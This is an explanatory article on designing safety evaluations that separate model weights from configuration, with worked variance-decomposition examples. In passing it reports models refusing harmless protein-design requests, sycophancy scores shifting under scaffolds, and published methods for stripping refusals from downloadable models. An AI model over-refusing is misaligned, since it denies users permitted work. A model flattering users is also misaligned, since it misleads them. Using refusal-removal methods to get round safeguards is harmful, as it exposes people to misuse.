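# How much of an AI model's behaviour comes from its weights and how much from its configuration

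## What does it mean to split behaviour between weights and configuration?

A large language model produces text by calculating with billions of numbers, its weights. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The weights are always used with a configuration, which the operator (the company or person who deploys the model) chooses by writing standing instructions, connecting the model to tools and other software, and setting how much randomness its answers contain. Each of these choices can change how the model responds to the same request. Safety evaluations, which measure things like how often a model refuses harmful requests, have mostly reported one figure per model. Some studies from 2025 and 2026 instead test several models under several configurations, and estimate how much of the variation in scores is associated with the model and how much with the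 configuration.

Amazon's Nova Pro illustrates the difficulty. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 36 requests about protein design, some involving harmless human proteins and others toxins or dangerous pathogens, and ran each request five times under each of four conditions. Nova Pro refused nothing when it had no standing instructions, when they described it as a senior biologist with professional judgement, or when they described the user as a credentialed researcher. It refused 86.7% of the time when instructed to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% of the time under the same four conditions.

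Nova Pro's refusal rates of zero and 86.7% are both correct, but each describes the model together with a particular set of instructions. The higher rate includes refusals of harmless requests, so it doesn't simply mean the model is safer. Of the 180 attempts, 120 concerned the riskier proteins and 60 concerned harmless ones. Nova Pro refused 156 attempts, so it must have refused at least 36 of the harmless ones.

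### Weights, configuration and measurement protocol

Most studies use a model's name as a proxy for its weights, because evaluators seldom have access to the numbers themselves. Configuration covers everything an operator sets around fixed weights. Its most visible part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages. The scaffold, which many sources call the "harness", is the program around the model that supplies tools, splits up tasks, retries failed steps and passes on results. Sampling settings control randomness. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and software draws one. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely fragments come up more often. Top-p limits the draw to the most probable candidates, and the random seed fixes the sequence of draws.

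A new configuration can change how a model works without changing whether it succeeds. In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, Breunig ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the coding tool Claude Code, once with the tool's own system prompt and once with the prompt from OpenAI's Codex. With the Claude Code prompt, the model tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. With the Codex prompt, it studied the documentation first and then wrote the solution in one go. The test was small and informal, and every combination solved its programming problems, so pass rates alone would not have shown the difference.

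Whether a difference in behaviour shows up in a score therefore depends on the measurement protocol: the test items, the answer format, the judge (often another language model that labels each response) and the scoring rule. The protocol is neither weights nor configuration, and changing it can change a score even when every response stays the same. Weidener and colleagues found an example with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Their first refusal count included responses that the judges had labelled non-responsive. On that count, R1 refused 93.3% of requests with no system prompt and 77.2% under the restrictive one. But one of the judges had applied the non-responsive label to long, substantive technical answers. When responses with that label were no longer counted as refusals, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%, so the restrictive prompt appeared to increase refusals rather than reduce them.

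The answer format is harder to classify because it changes both what the model reads and how the evaluator scores the answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on the same items as multiple-choice and open questions, and found gaps of roughly 5 to 20 percentage points on several benchmarks. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the gaps reflect the combined effect of format and scoring.

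### A score as a sum

To separate the effects of weights and configuration, an evaluator varies both and keeps the protocol constant. A factor is something the evaluator deliberately varies, such as the model or the system prompt. Its levels are the values it takes, and a cell is one combination of levels, such as Nova Pro under the restrictive prompt. The comparison by Weidener and colleagues has twenty cells because it tests five models under four sets of instructions.

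The score in each cell is then a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + configuration effect + interaction + residual

or, in symbols, for model *m* in configuration *c*:

y(m, c) = μ + α(m) + β(c) + γ(m, c) + ε

The overall mean μ is the average over all cells. The model effect α is the difference between one model's average over all configurations and μ. The configuration effect β is the difference between one configuration's average over all models and μ. These two are main effects, which are the average differences that a factor makes over all levels of the other factor. The interaction γ is the part of a cell's score that the main effects do not explain, because a configuration affects this model differently from the others. The residual ε is whatever remains, including chance, since a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time.

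This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the terms. Two models receive the same harmful requests under two system prompts, and the table gives the percentage of requests each model refuses under each prompt.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Average | 80 | 65 | 72.5 |

On average, model A refuses 5 points more than model B, which is the main effect of the model. Prompt 1 produces on average 15 points more refusals than prompt 2, which is the main effect of the prompt. If these were the only effects, model A under prompt 1 would score the overall average plus half of each difference, or 72.5 + 2.5 + 7.5 = 82.5. It scores 90, and the extra 7.5 points are the interaction. The other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 7.5 points, either above or below.

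Moving from prompt 1 to prompt 2 lowers model A's refusal rate by 30 points and leaves model B's unchanged, so the average drop of 15 points describes neither model. Model A's refusal rate is 20 points higher than model B's under prompt 1 and 10 points lower under prompt 2, although its average in the table's margin is 5 points higher. Not every interaction between model and prompt reverses a ranking. If model A's refusal rate were 75% under prompt 2, its lead would only shrink from 20 points to 5.

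Both patterns occur in real data. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, held the test items fixed for each model and changed the system prompt. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, which is consistent with a main effect. Gringras found an interaction when he placed models in a map-reduce scaffold, which breaks a request into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and merges the results. On the same test of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), with the same items, Claude Opus 4.6's safety score fell 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose 18.8, an average gain of one point.

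Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, write a similar sum for tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They add terms for the individual task and, because each result is simply success or failure, they apply the sum to the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) instead of to a percentage. Interactions deserve more attention than main effects in any ranking, they explain, because subtracting one model's score from another's removes the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally but does not remove an interaction. This cancellation works only if all the models were tested with the same scaffolds, so it fails when each developer reports results from its own scaffold.

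Researchers use the sizes of these terms to calculate what share of the variation in scores is associated with each source. The US standards agency NIST applies statistical models of this general kind to 22 language models in its report AI 800-3.

### Borderline cases

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through before it answers. It counts as configuration because the operator chooses it and it doesn't change the weights. Hardy and colleagues treat one model at two effort levels as two models, because their main dataset lists them that way. This counts the setting's effect as part of the model effect, though the setting's effect can itself be an interaction, meaning that it differs from model to model. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that high effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered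 that of a sixth, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 3.7. Some of the tasks contained a problem in the shared workspace that was outside everyone's assignment. On those that Kimi could solve alone at both settings, it passed 52% of test runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort, where it concentrated on its own assignment and read less of the workspace. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), changing only this setting shifted models' choices of action on 285 prompts, again by amounts that differed between models.

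Effort levels are also hard to compare across providers, because "low", "medium" and "high" are positions on each provider's own scale and do not stand for equal amounts of reasoning. In *RT-Safe* (2026), a safety test in which models steer along routes in real time, the default was the lowest tested setting for OpenAI's Sol and the middle one for every other model. Sol's collision count fell from 36.8 at that default to 28.2 at medium effort, then rose to 31.5 at the higher level, so whether extra effort looks safer depends on the starting level. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) adds that users cannot observe how much reasoning they receive.

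Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Strictly speaking, this produces a new set of weights, but the model usually keeps its old name, and the hosting company often decides whether to quantize, as it would decide a configuration setting. Researchers who record only the model's name cannot distinguish the effects of quantization from the effects of the host's other settings.

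Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the weights. So do the methods people use to remove refusals from a downloadable model and publish a safety-stripped version. Each variant is a separate level of the model factor and needs its own test. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within model families than between them. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, the over-refusal rate was 6.62% for Llama-2-7B and 8.61% for the much later Llama-3.1-8B. But both are official releases from a developer that wanted some refusals, so these results give no reason to expect similar rates once somebody has deliberately trained the refusals away.

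Weights and configuration are hardest to separate in commercial interfaces, because a customer's request may pass through hidden instructions and filters before reaching the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems screened requests to Fable 5, and if they flagged one as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that users would be told each time. But a safety test may consist almost entirely of such requests, so an evaluator who tested "Fable 5" on biological hazards would mostly have scored Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single model with two sets of safeguards. For the versions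 in between, paddo's blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) points to a 5.1-point gap on the Terminal-Bench benchmark between products with identical weights.

Claude Opus 4.7's steadiness compared with Nova Pro now seems less attributable to its weights. Most refusals by Anthropic's models in that comparison were blocked responses from the company's service. In the main RefusalBench test, 2,218 of their 2,223 refusals carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the refusals to the whole access path, meaning the model plus whatever Anthropic places before and after it. A filter that acts identically under every system prompt raises a model's refusal rate under all of them. That increase is counted as part of the model effect, even though the filter is outside the weights. This is one reason a large share for "the model" does not by itself identify a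 cause.

The effects of weights and configuration are easier to separate in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. An evaluator can run the same weights under every configuration, write the entire system prompt, choose the precision and sampling settings, leave out any filter, and repeat the test on the same weights a year later. Ten of the 13 models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested have open weights. An evaluator who rents such a model from a hosting service loses part of this advantage, because the host then makes some of these choices.

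### Reading a score from another configuration

A published safety score usually comes from one cell. When someone deploys the model in a different configuration, the overall mean and the model effect stay the same, but the configuration effect and the interaction change to unknown values. This is common. Gringras points out that developers report safety benchmarks from direct calls to a bare model, while many deployed models work inside scaffolds.

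If the interaction between weights and configuration is small, changing the configuration may shift two models' scores but not which model is safer, whereas a large interaction can change both. A biology laboratory that picked Nova Pro for its near-zero refusals and then added a cautious system prompt could find that it declines most requests, including harmless ones. An operator who picked it for its 86.7% refusal rate under restrictive instructions, and later replaced them with friendlier ones, could find that it no longer refuses anything.

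How much the separation matters also depends on the decision. A company buying a finished product needs the score of the exact combination of model and scaffold it will run, and as Hardy and colleagues note, a good fit between the two is part of what the company is paying for. A regulator comparing models that thousands of operators will each configure differently has to treat that fit as measurement error, and needs the model effect along with some idea of how large the interactions between model and configuration are.

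## How is an evaluation that crosses models with configurations designed?

The evaluator first writes down the claim to be tested, because a company buying a finished product and a regulator comparing models need different experiments. NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter on designing experiments, distinguishes narrow comparisons, which use one common set of conditions, from broad ones, which deliberately vary the background conditions. "Model A refuses more harmful requests than model B in our customer-service app" is a narrow claim, and two cells, one for each model, are enough to test it. "Model A refuses more harmful requests than model B, whatever system prompt an operator writes" is a broad claim, so testing it requires many system prompts, each tried on both models.

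### What changing one factor at a time misses

The next step is to choose the factors. Changing them one at a time from a single starting configuration saves money, but it can miss interactions between them. In the invented example of models A and B, suppose the evaluator starts with model B under prompt 2, which refuses 70% of harmful requests. Model B also refuses 70% under prompt 1, and model A refuses 60% under prompt 2. From these three results, the evaluator would conclude that the prompt makes no difference and expect model A to refuse 60% under prompt 1 as well. It actually refuses 90%, but the evaluator never ran that combination.

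The same thing happens with real data. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) compared five changes to the design and training of a small language model. One of them, an attention gate, lowered the model's prediction error by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline. Across 16 combinations of the five changes, it raised the error by an average of 0.0018, which is within the noise.

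### Choosing levels: sensitivity and steerability

When an evaluation varies the system prompt, the choice of prompts determines what the results can mean. Using several wordings of the same instruction tests sensitivity, which is how much behaviour depends on details that should make no difference. Using prompts that ask for different behaviour tests steerability, which is how far an operator can move the model on purpose. A large effect is a defect in a sensitivity test but may be what the operator wants in a steerability test. Nova Pro's jump in refusals under restrictive instructions is an example of steerability. On sensitivity, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an accuracy gap of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters, though that result dates from 2024 and concerns older models.

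A sensitivity test needs a rule for which wordings count as equivalent. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the way of scoring to stay the same. One of his five prompts for a multiple-choice test broke this rule by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt, and prompts then accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong instead would have raised that figure to 70%. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on simulated data, also warns against the opposite mistake of using nearly identical wordings, which make a model look steadier than it is.

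One experiment can test both steerability and sensitivity if it separates their effects. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, at three levels of clarity and in three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. Comparing families tests steerability, and comparing wordings within a family and clarity level tests sensitivity. An evaluator who treated all 72 prompts as levels of a single factor would get one number that mixes the two effects and can't be used to measure either property.

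### Fixed and random factors

A factor is fixed when the conclusions concern only the levels in the experiment, such as six particular models. It is random when the levels are a sample from a larger set, as when ten wordings represent all the wordings operators might use. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random. He treats models as fixed because people usually pick them deliberately, and temperature as fixed because it works more like a dose than a sample.

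Whether to treat the tested models as a sample of capable models or as the only models of interest depends on the claim, and the choice changes the results. In Kishore's simulated example, three models grade 120 pieces of writing under four prompts. The generalizability coefficient measures, from 0 to 1, how well a ranking would hold under other conditions of the same kind. The same data give a coefficient of 0.93 if the three models stand for capable models in general, and 0.98 for the narrower claim about those three alone.

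A random factor also needs enough levels to support conclusions about the population they were drawn from. Kishore estimated the variance due to the four prompts at 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996, and he recommends six to ten checked wordings instead. An evaluator with only four system prompts is better off treating them as fixed, for instance as four policies that an operator is considering.

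### Items, repeats and scoring

Every combination of model and configuration should be tested on the same items, because otherwise a model can look safer just because it received easier requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth's comparisons between prompts meet this condition, but their comparisons between models are less reliable. In the refusal analysis, the open-weight models were tested on 850 requests each, but cost limited the three commercial models to between 28 and 30. With 30 requests, one changed answer moves the refusal rate by 3.3 percentage points. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore added comparisons on matched items.

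The number of items determines the smallest difference the evaluation can reliably detect. Gringras calculated beforehand that 500 items per cell would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the safety score from 90% to about 84%. By the same formula, 100 items per cell would give that chance only if the fall were about 15 points or more. The formula underestimates the evaluation's sensitivity because it ignores the precision gained by reusing the same items across cells. Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. A two-by-two interaction is a difference between two differences, so if all four cells are equally noisy, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single difference between cells.

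A repeat is another run of the same item in the same cell. If a study has only one score for each pairing of model and prompt, the evaluator can't separate the interaction γ from the residual ε, because each score contains their sum. Testing many items in each cell helps, but with one run per item, the evaluator still can't separate chance from effects specific to that combination of model, configuration and item. In Sengupta's training experiment, one run of each of the 16 combinations gave 16 scores for 16 unknown quantities, leaving no data to estimate the noise. A standard workaround, which infers the noise from the spread of the effects, put the standard deviation between runs near 0.020. Repeated runs put it at 0.0036, low enough to detect one main effect and several interactions that had been indistinguishable from noise.

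The evaluator should set the scoring rule before seeing any results, including how to handle empty or unreadable answers. Hiding the configuration from the judge also helps. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge model received only the response, because seeing an instruction to refuse might have made it more likely to label an ambiguous answer a refusal.

### Pilot, preregistration and raw outputs

Messing recommends a pilot, a small trial of the whole procedure, that crosses the factors that will vary in deployment to find where the variation lies before spending the full budget. In his safety example, three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error of the average score by 49%, at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the cost. A pilot also reveals prompts that break the answer format and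 items so easy or hard that every model scores alike.

The evaluator then preregisters the plan by publishing the hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting the data. This makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Plans still change, and Gringras lists his changes in a table, including the addition of a sixth AI model and the use of a different statistical model.

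Somebody has to read the raw outputs alongside their scores. By doing this, Gringras found that an apparent 48-point gap in a side experiment came from a bug in the code that extracted the answers. He also had to discard 2,000 answers filed under Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

### The cost of a full design

Suppose an evaluator wants to cross six models with four system prompts, three scaffolds and two temperatures, and to run 100 items three times in each cell. A full design includes every combination:

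6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 cells

144 cells × 100 items × 3 repeats = 43,200 runs

The cost may be higher than this suggests, because a scaffold that splits up tasks calls the model several times in one run, and a judge adds further calls. But every run provides information about all four factors. Each model gets 7,200 runs, each system prompt 10,800, and each pairing of model and prompt 1,800. Separate experiments can't reuse runs in this way. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a depression trial that needed 632 participants to test seven treatment components together. Seven separate trials, each able to detect an effect of the same size, would have needed about 632 participants each.

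The evaluator can also divide the same number of runs differently, for example by testing twelve system prompts with one run per item instead of four prompts with three runs per item.

### Running only some of the cells

A fractional design runs a chosen subset of the cells. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used one to study four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator. Each could be switched on or off: a search tool for the documentation (retrieval), a check that blocks the agent from finishing with an invalid file, a validator the agent can call while working, and a cheat sheet in the system prompt. Of the 16 cells in the full design, they ran the eight with an even number of additions switched on. The scores measure similarity to a correct file on a scale from 0 to 1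 and are averaged over three runs.

| Retrieval | Finish check | Validator | Cheat sheet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off | 0.910 |
| on | off | off | on | 0.885 |
| off | on | off | on | 0.919 |
| on | on | off | off | 0.857 |
| off | off | on | on | 0.921 |
| on | off | on | off | 0.893 |
| off | on | on | off | 0.917 |
| on | on | on | on | 0.885 |

The four cells with retrieval average 0.880 and the four without it average 0.917, so retrieval's main effect is −0.037. Each of the other parts is on in half of the cells with retrieval and half of those without, so their main effects cancel out in this comparison.

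The interactions are less clear. To estimate the interaction between retrieval and the finish check, the evaluator compares the cells where both are on or both are off with the cells where only one is on. The first group averages about 0.010 lower. But in those same four cells the validator and the cheat sheet are also both on or both off, so the figure is equally an estimate of their interaction. Statisticians call effects that share an estimate aliased. One reason Ho and colleagues give for not testing parts one at a time is that two parts may help only in combination. With their eight cells, an evaluator can detect that such a pair exists but can't tell which of two pairs it is. Each main effect is also aliased with the interaction of the other three parts.

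Running a larger fraction of the combinations aliases effects with interactions among more factors. Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes, which aliases main effects with four-way interactions and two-way interactions with three-way ones. Repeating the runs measures noise but doesn't separate the aliased effects. Chen (2026) proves in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* that a fraction estimates the sum of the aliased effects, each with a plus or minus sign, so two large effects can cancel and look like no effect. The usual defence is that interactions among many factors tend to be small, which is risky to assume in safety evaluation. Under the map-reduce scaffold, Llama 4 gained a lot on Gringras's sycophancy test but only 0.9 points over four benchmarks combined, while Claude Opus 4.6's loss was about the same on both. The difference in the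 scaffold's effect on the two models therefore depended on the test, which is a three-way interaction.

Chen also shows that concentrating a fixed number of runs in fewer cells doesn't by itself make the estimates more precise. Testing only a fraction of the cells is worth the resulting ambiguity mainly when each additional cell requires extra work, such as building another scaffold, or when the evaluator can't carry out the full number of runs.

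The example with 43,200 runs has factors with six, four, three and two levels, so the on-or-off halving doesn't apply. Software can instead search for a D-optimal subset, the set of cells that estimates a chosen list of effects with the greatest joint precision. The overall mean, the main effects and all the two-way interactions come to 53 quantities. A well-chosen half of the cells, 72 in all, could estimate them with 21,600 runs, provided the higher interactions are small. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) preregistered such a subset, with 242 configurations, for systems that look up documents before answering. Database problems and limits on the model service reduced this to 167. These were still enough to estimate the main effects and 28 two-way interactions, with less power where one setting was missing.

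An evaluator with very many candidate factors can first screen for those that matter. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 optional prompt components by testing 21 of the 455 possible three-component prompts on the same 200 problems. Fifteen components form 105 pairs, so 21 scores cannot separate all the interactions. The screening also used only one model. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) found that the best prompts for one model can be poor for another, so components chosen by screening on one model may be the wrong ones to cross with six models.

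### Bundled scaffolds, empty cells and scores at the limit

Scaffolds usually come with their own prompts, and Gringras notes that his comparisons cannot separate a scaffold's structure from its internal prompts. One remedy is to add a cell in which the bare model receives the scaffold's instructions. Another is to switch each part on and off separately. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) did this for an agent that translates mathematics into computer-checkable form, running all eight combinations of a translation model, error feedback and search. Parts that are switched separately can still overlap. Ho and colleagues' finish check and validator run the same test on the file, so the effect of one depends partly on whether the other is on. System prompts can also interfere directly with scaffolds. In a trial with GPT-5.2, Gringras found that a restrictive system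 prompt stopped another scaffold from working in all ten cases he tried. A design that crosses system prompts with scaffolds should therefore check that the scaffold still runs in every cell.

Empty cells distort averages. Discarding the mislabelled Gemini answers left that model with no results for sycophancy, the test on which models scored lowest. Gemini's average of 89.6% without a scaffold covers three benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.6's 85.2% covers four, so the two figures don't show which model is safer. Statistical models work well when a few answers are missing at random, but they cannot estimate an interaction in a cell that nobody ran. Public leaderboards have this problem on a large scale, because most models appear with only a few scaffolds.

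Scores near 0% or 100% can hide an effect or create the appearance of an interaction. In Ho and colleagues' easier tasks, the agent scored 0.910 without additions, and adding the validator and cheat sheet raised its score by only 0.011. On harder tasks, the same additions raised it by 0.048. An apparent interaction can arise if a cautious prompt raises one model's refusal rate from 60% to 80% and another's from 95% to 98%. The prompt seems to affect the first model far more in percentage points, but it multiplies the odds of refusal by roughly 2.6 for both. Analysing log-odds removes this kind of interaction, but it doesn't help with a model that refuses everything under every prompt. The evaluator needs different items for that model, preferably before the main run.

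## How are the results turned into shares of variance?

The usual starting point is analysis of variance, which squares each score's distance from the overall mean, adds up the squares, and splits the total into parts due to the model, the configuration and their interaction. In this invented table, each score is the percentage of unsafe responses from one of three models in one of three configurations.

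| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Configuration 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| Model B | 8 | 24 | 28 | 20 |
| Model C | 18 | 26 | 34 | 26 |
| Average | 12 | 20 | 28 | 20 |

### The calculation by hand

The evaluator first subtracts the overall mean of 20 from each of the nine scores and squares the result, so that scores above and below the mean don't cancel. Adding the squares gives the total sum of squares:

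100 + 100 + 4 + 144 + 16 + 64 + 4 + 36 + 196 = 664

Model A averages 6 points below the overall mean, model B equals it, and model C averages 6 points above it. Each of these effects applies to three cells, so the sum of squares for the model is:

3 × [(−6)² + 0² + 6²] = 216

The configurations average 8 points below the mean, exactly on it, and 8 points above it:

3 × [(−8)² + 0² + 8²] = 384

For model A in configuration 1, the two main effects predict 20 − 6 − 8 = 6. The actual score is 10, so the interaction is +4. The same subtraction in every cell gives:

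| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Configuration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Model B | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four cells each contribute 4² = 16, so the interaction's sum of squares is 64. The three parts add up to the total, 216 + 384 + 64 = 664. Dividing each part by the total gives its share of variance, η² (eta squared):

η² = sum of squares for the effect ÷ total sum of squares

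The model's share is 216/664, or 33%, the configuration's is 58% and the interaction's is 10%. (They add up to 101% because of rounding.) Although the interaction has the smallest share, it makes model B safer than model A in configuration 1, while A is safer in the other two.

### Partial η² and ω²

Many studies report partial η² instead, which leaves the other factors out of the denominator:

partial η² = sum of squares for the effect ÷ (sum of squares for the effect + residual sum of squares)

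This can make a minor factor look large. Suppose the evaluator runs all nine cells at a low and a high temperature, and each pair of scores averages to the figure in the table. The higher temperature adds one point in three cells, two points in another three and three points in the rest. There are now 18 scores, so the earlier sums of squares double to 432, 768 and 128. On average, scores are one point above the mean at the high temperature and one point below it at the low temperature, so temperature's sum of squares is 18. Its effect varies slightly between cells, which leaves a residual sum of squares of 3. Temperature's η² is 18/1,349, or 1.3%, but its partial η² is 18/21, or 86%, compared with 99% for the model.

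Partial η² is useful for comparing studies with similar designs. Ordinary η² is hard to compare between studies because varying an additional factor increases the total variance, as Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. But only ordinary η² divides a single total between the factors, so it is the better version for judging whether the model or the configuration accounts for more.

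Both versions tend to be too high. Even if a factor has no effect, chance differences between runs will keep its averages from being exactly equal, so its sum of squares will be above zero. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* therefore recommends corrected measures such as ω² (omega squared), which subtracts the amount that chance would contribute on average:

ω² = (SS − df × MS) ÷ (total sum of squares + MS)

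SS is the effect's sum of squares, and df is its degrees of freedom, the number of independent differences the effect contains. With three models and three configurations, df is two for models, two for configurations and four for their interaction. MS is the residual sum of squares divided by the residual degrees of freedom.

The evaluator needs repeated runs to estimate the residual. Suppose the evaluator runs every cell twice under identical settings, instead of varying the temperature, and the two scores always differ by 8 points. Each of the 18 scores is then 4 points from its cell's average, so the residual sum of squares is 18 × 4² = 288. With nine degrees of freedom, the mean square (MS) is 32.

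| Source | Sum of squares | df | η² | Partial η² | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 432 | 2 | 27% | 60% | 22% |
| Configuration | 768 | 2 | 48% | 73% | 43% |
| Interaction | 128 | 4 | 8% | 31% | 0% |
| Residual | 288 | 9 | 18% | | |

The interaction's corrected share is zero because its observed sum of squares, 128, equals the average that chance alone would produce with runs this noisy (4 × 32).

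Lakens describes the difference between η² and ω² as typically small, and it shrinks as the sample grows. But tests of AI agents are expensive and often have only a few repeats. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on four groups of medical tasks, three times each. It split the variation as in the table above and reported η². The interaction between model and scaffold accounted for 14.4% of the variation on the tasks of finding facts in long patient histories and 14.1% on the tasks of processing clinical data. Differences between repeated runs, which are the residual, accounted for 12.8% for the patient histories and 39.8% for the clinical data. The interaction has 16 degrees of freedom and the residual has 50, so ω² is about 10% for the patient histories and 1.4% for the clinical data. Almost all of the apparent interaction in the clinical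 data tasks could be chance.

### Keeping the individual items

Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before splitting the variation. An evaluator who wants to know how much the items themselves contribute must keep each response separate, and usually fits a crossed random-effects model:

y = μ + item + model + configuration + item×model + item×configuration + model×configuration + residual

The analysis is crossed because the same items appear with every model and every configuration. The item×model term captures requests that cause trouble for one model but not another. "Random effects" means the analysis treats the effects in each term as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates that distribution's variance. These estimates are the variance components, and a term's share is its component divided by the sum of all the components.

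This method gives slightly different shares even for the nine scores in the first table. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives 108 for the model, 192 for the configuration and 16 for the interaction. A model's average over only three configurations still contains some of the interaction, so the evaluator subtracts it:

model: (108 − 16) ÷ 3 = 30.7

configuration: (192 − 16) ÷ 3 = 58.7

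interaction and residual together: 16

The shares are now 29%, 56% and 15%, instead of 33%, 58% and 10%. The η² values describe these nine scores, whereas the variance components estimate how much scores would vary among models and configurations of the same kind.

With more terms, evaluators use software, which commonly applies restricted maximum likelihood (REML). For the complete, balanced data in Kishore's simulation, REML and the hand method agreed to three decimal places. REML also works when scattered ratings are missing. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no component changed by more than 0.001.

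Repeating each question separates two kinds of variation that an average score hides: differences between questions and inconsistency in the answers to each one. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which the tested models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question more consistently on word problems about small tables than on questions about whether an argument is logically valid, but their scores varied more from one table problem to the next. More repeats would therefore mainly help to measure performance on the logic questions, while more questions would mainly help with the table problems.

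### Yes-or-no outcomes

For single safe-or-unsafe responses, a sum of effects can predict impossible probabilities, such as −5% or 104%, so the logistic version of the model uses log-odds:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = μ + item + model + configuration + item×model + item×configuration + model×configuration

The formula no longer has a residual, because the probability p already determines how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. To calculate shares that include chance, statisticians imagine a hidden continuous score behind each response. The score is the right-hand side of the formula plus random noise, and the response is unsafe whenever the score is above zero. In the logistic model, this noise has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, for every dataset, because it sets the unit for everything else in the model.

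Studies differ on whether they count this fixed amount, 3.29, in the total. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software faults. The variance components were 1.66 for the model, 1.19 for the scaffold and 0.29 for the particular pairing of the two, which also included noise between runs. The paper left out chance and the differences between tasks because it aimed to divide up the agents' ability. The shares are therefore 53%, 38% and 9%. Adding 3.29 to the total would cut the model's share to 26% without changing any of the results. *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) gives standard formulas for such shares, but readers still need to check what a study counts in its total.

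The fixed residual also causes a problem when an evaluator adds terms to the statistical model. In ordinary analysis of variance, a new term that explains some of the chance variation makes the residual smaller. In a logistic model the residual can't shrink, so the whole scale stretches and the other components tend to grow. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* warns that variance components therefore can't be compared directly between logistic models with different terms. If the AI model's component rises after the evaluator adds item effects, that doesn't necessarily mean the AI models differ more than the first analysis suggested.

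Using log-odds also changes the shares, because log-odds give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Converting the nine percentages in the first table to log-odds and repeating the hand calculation gives shares of 30% for the model, 55% for the configuration and 14% for the interaction. Model C, which had no interaction in percentage points, now has one. The shares can shift more than this in real data. The 2.7% share that Messing found for prompt wording rises to 6.1% on the logistic scale.

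The better scale depends on the question. An operator who expects a million requests needs percentage points, because these show how many more responses will be unsafe. Log-odds suit comparisons that include models close to 0% or 100%.

### Missing combinations

The shares in the first table can be added together because every model appears in every configuration equally often. Suppose the evaluator could not run model A in configuration 3. Model A's average would drop from 14 to 10, only because its worst configuration is missing. The total sum of squares for the remaining eight scores is 659.5. Considered separately, the model accounts for 307.5 of this (47%) and the configuration for 433.5 (66%). These shares add up to more than 100% because some of the variation could be attributed to either factor.

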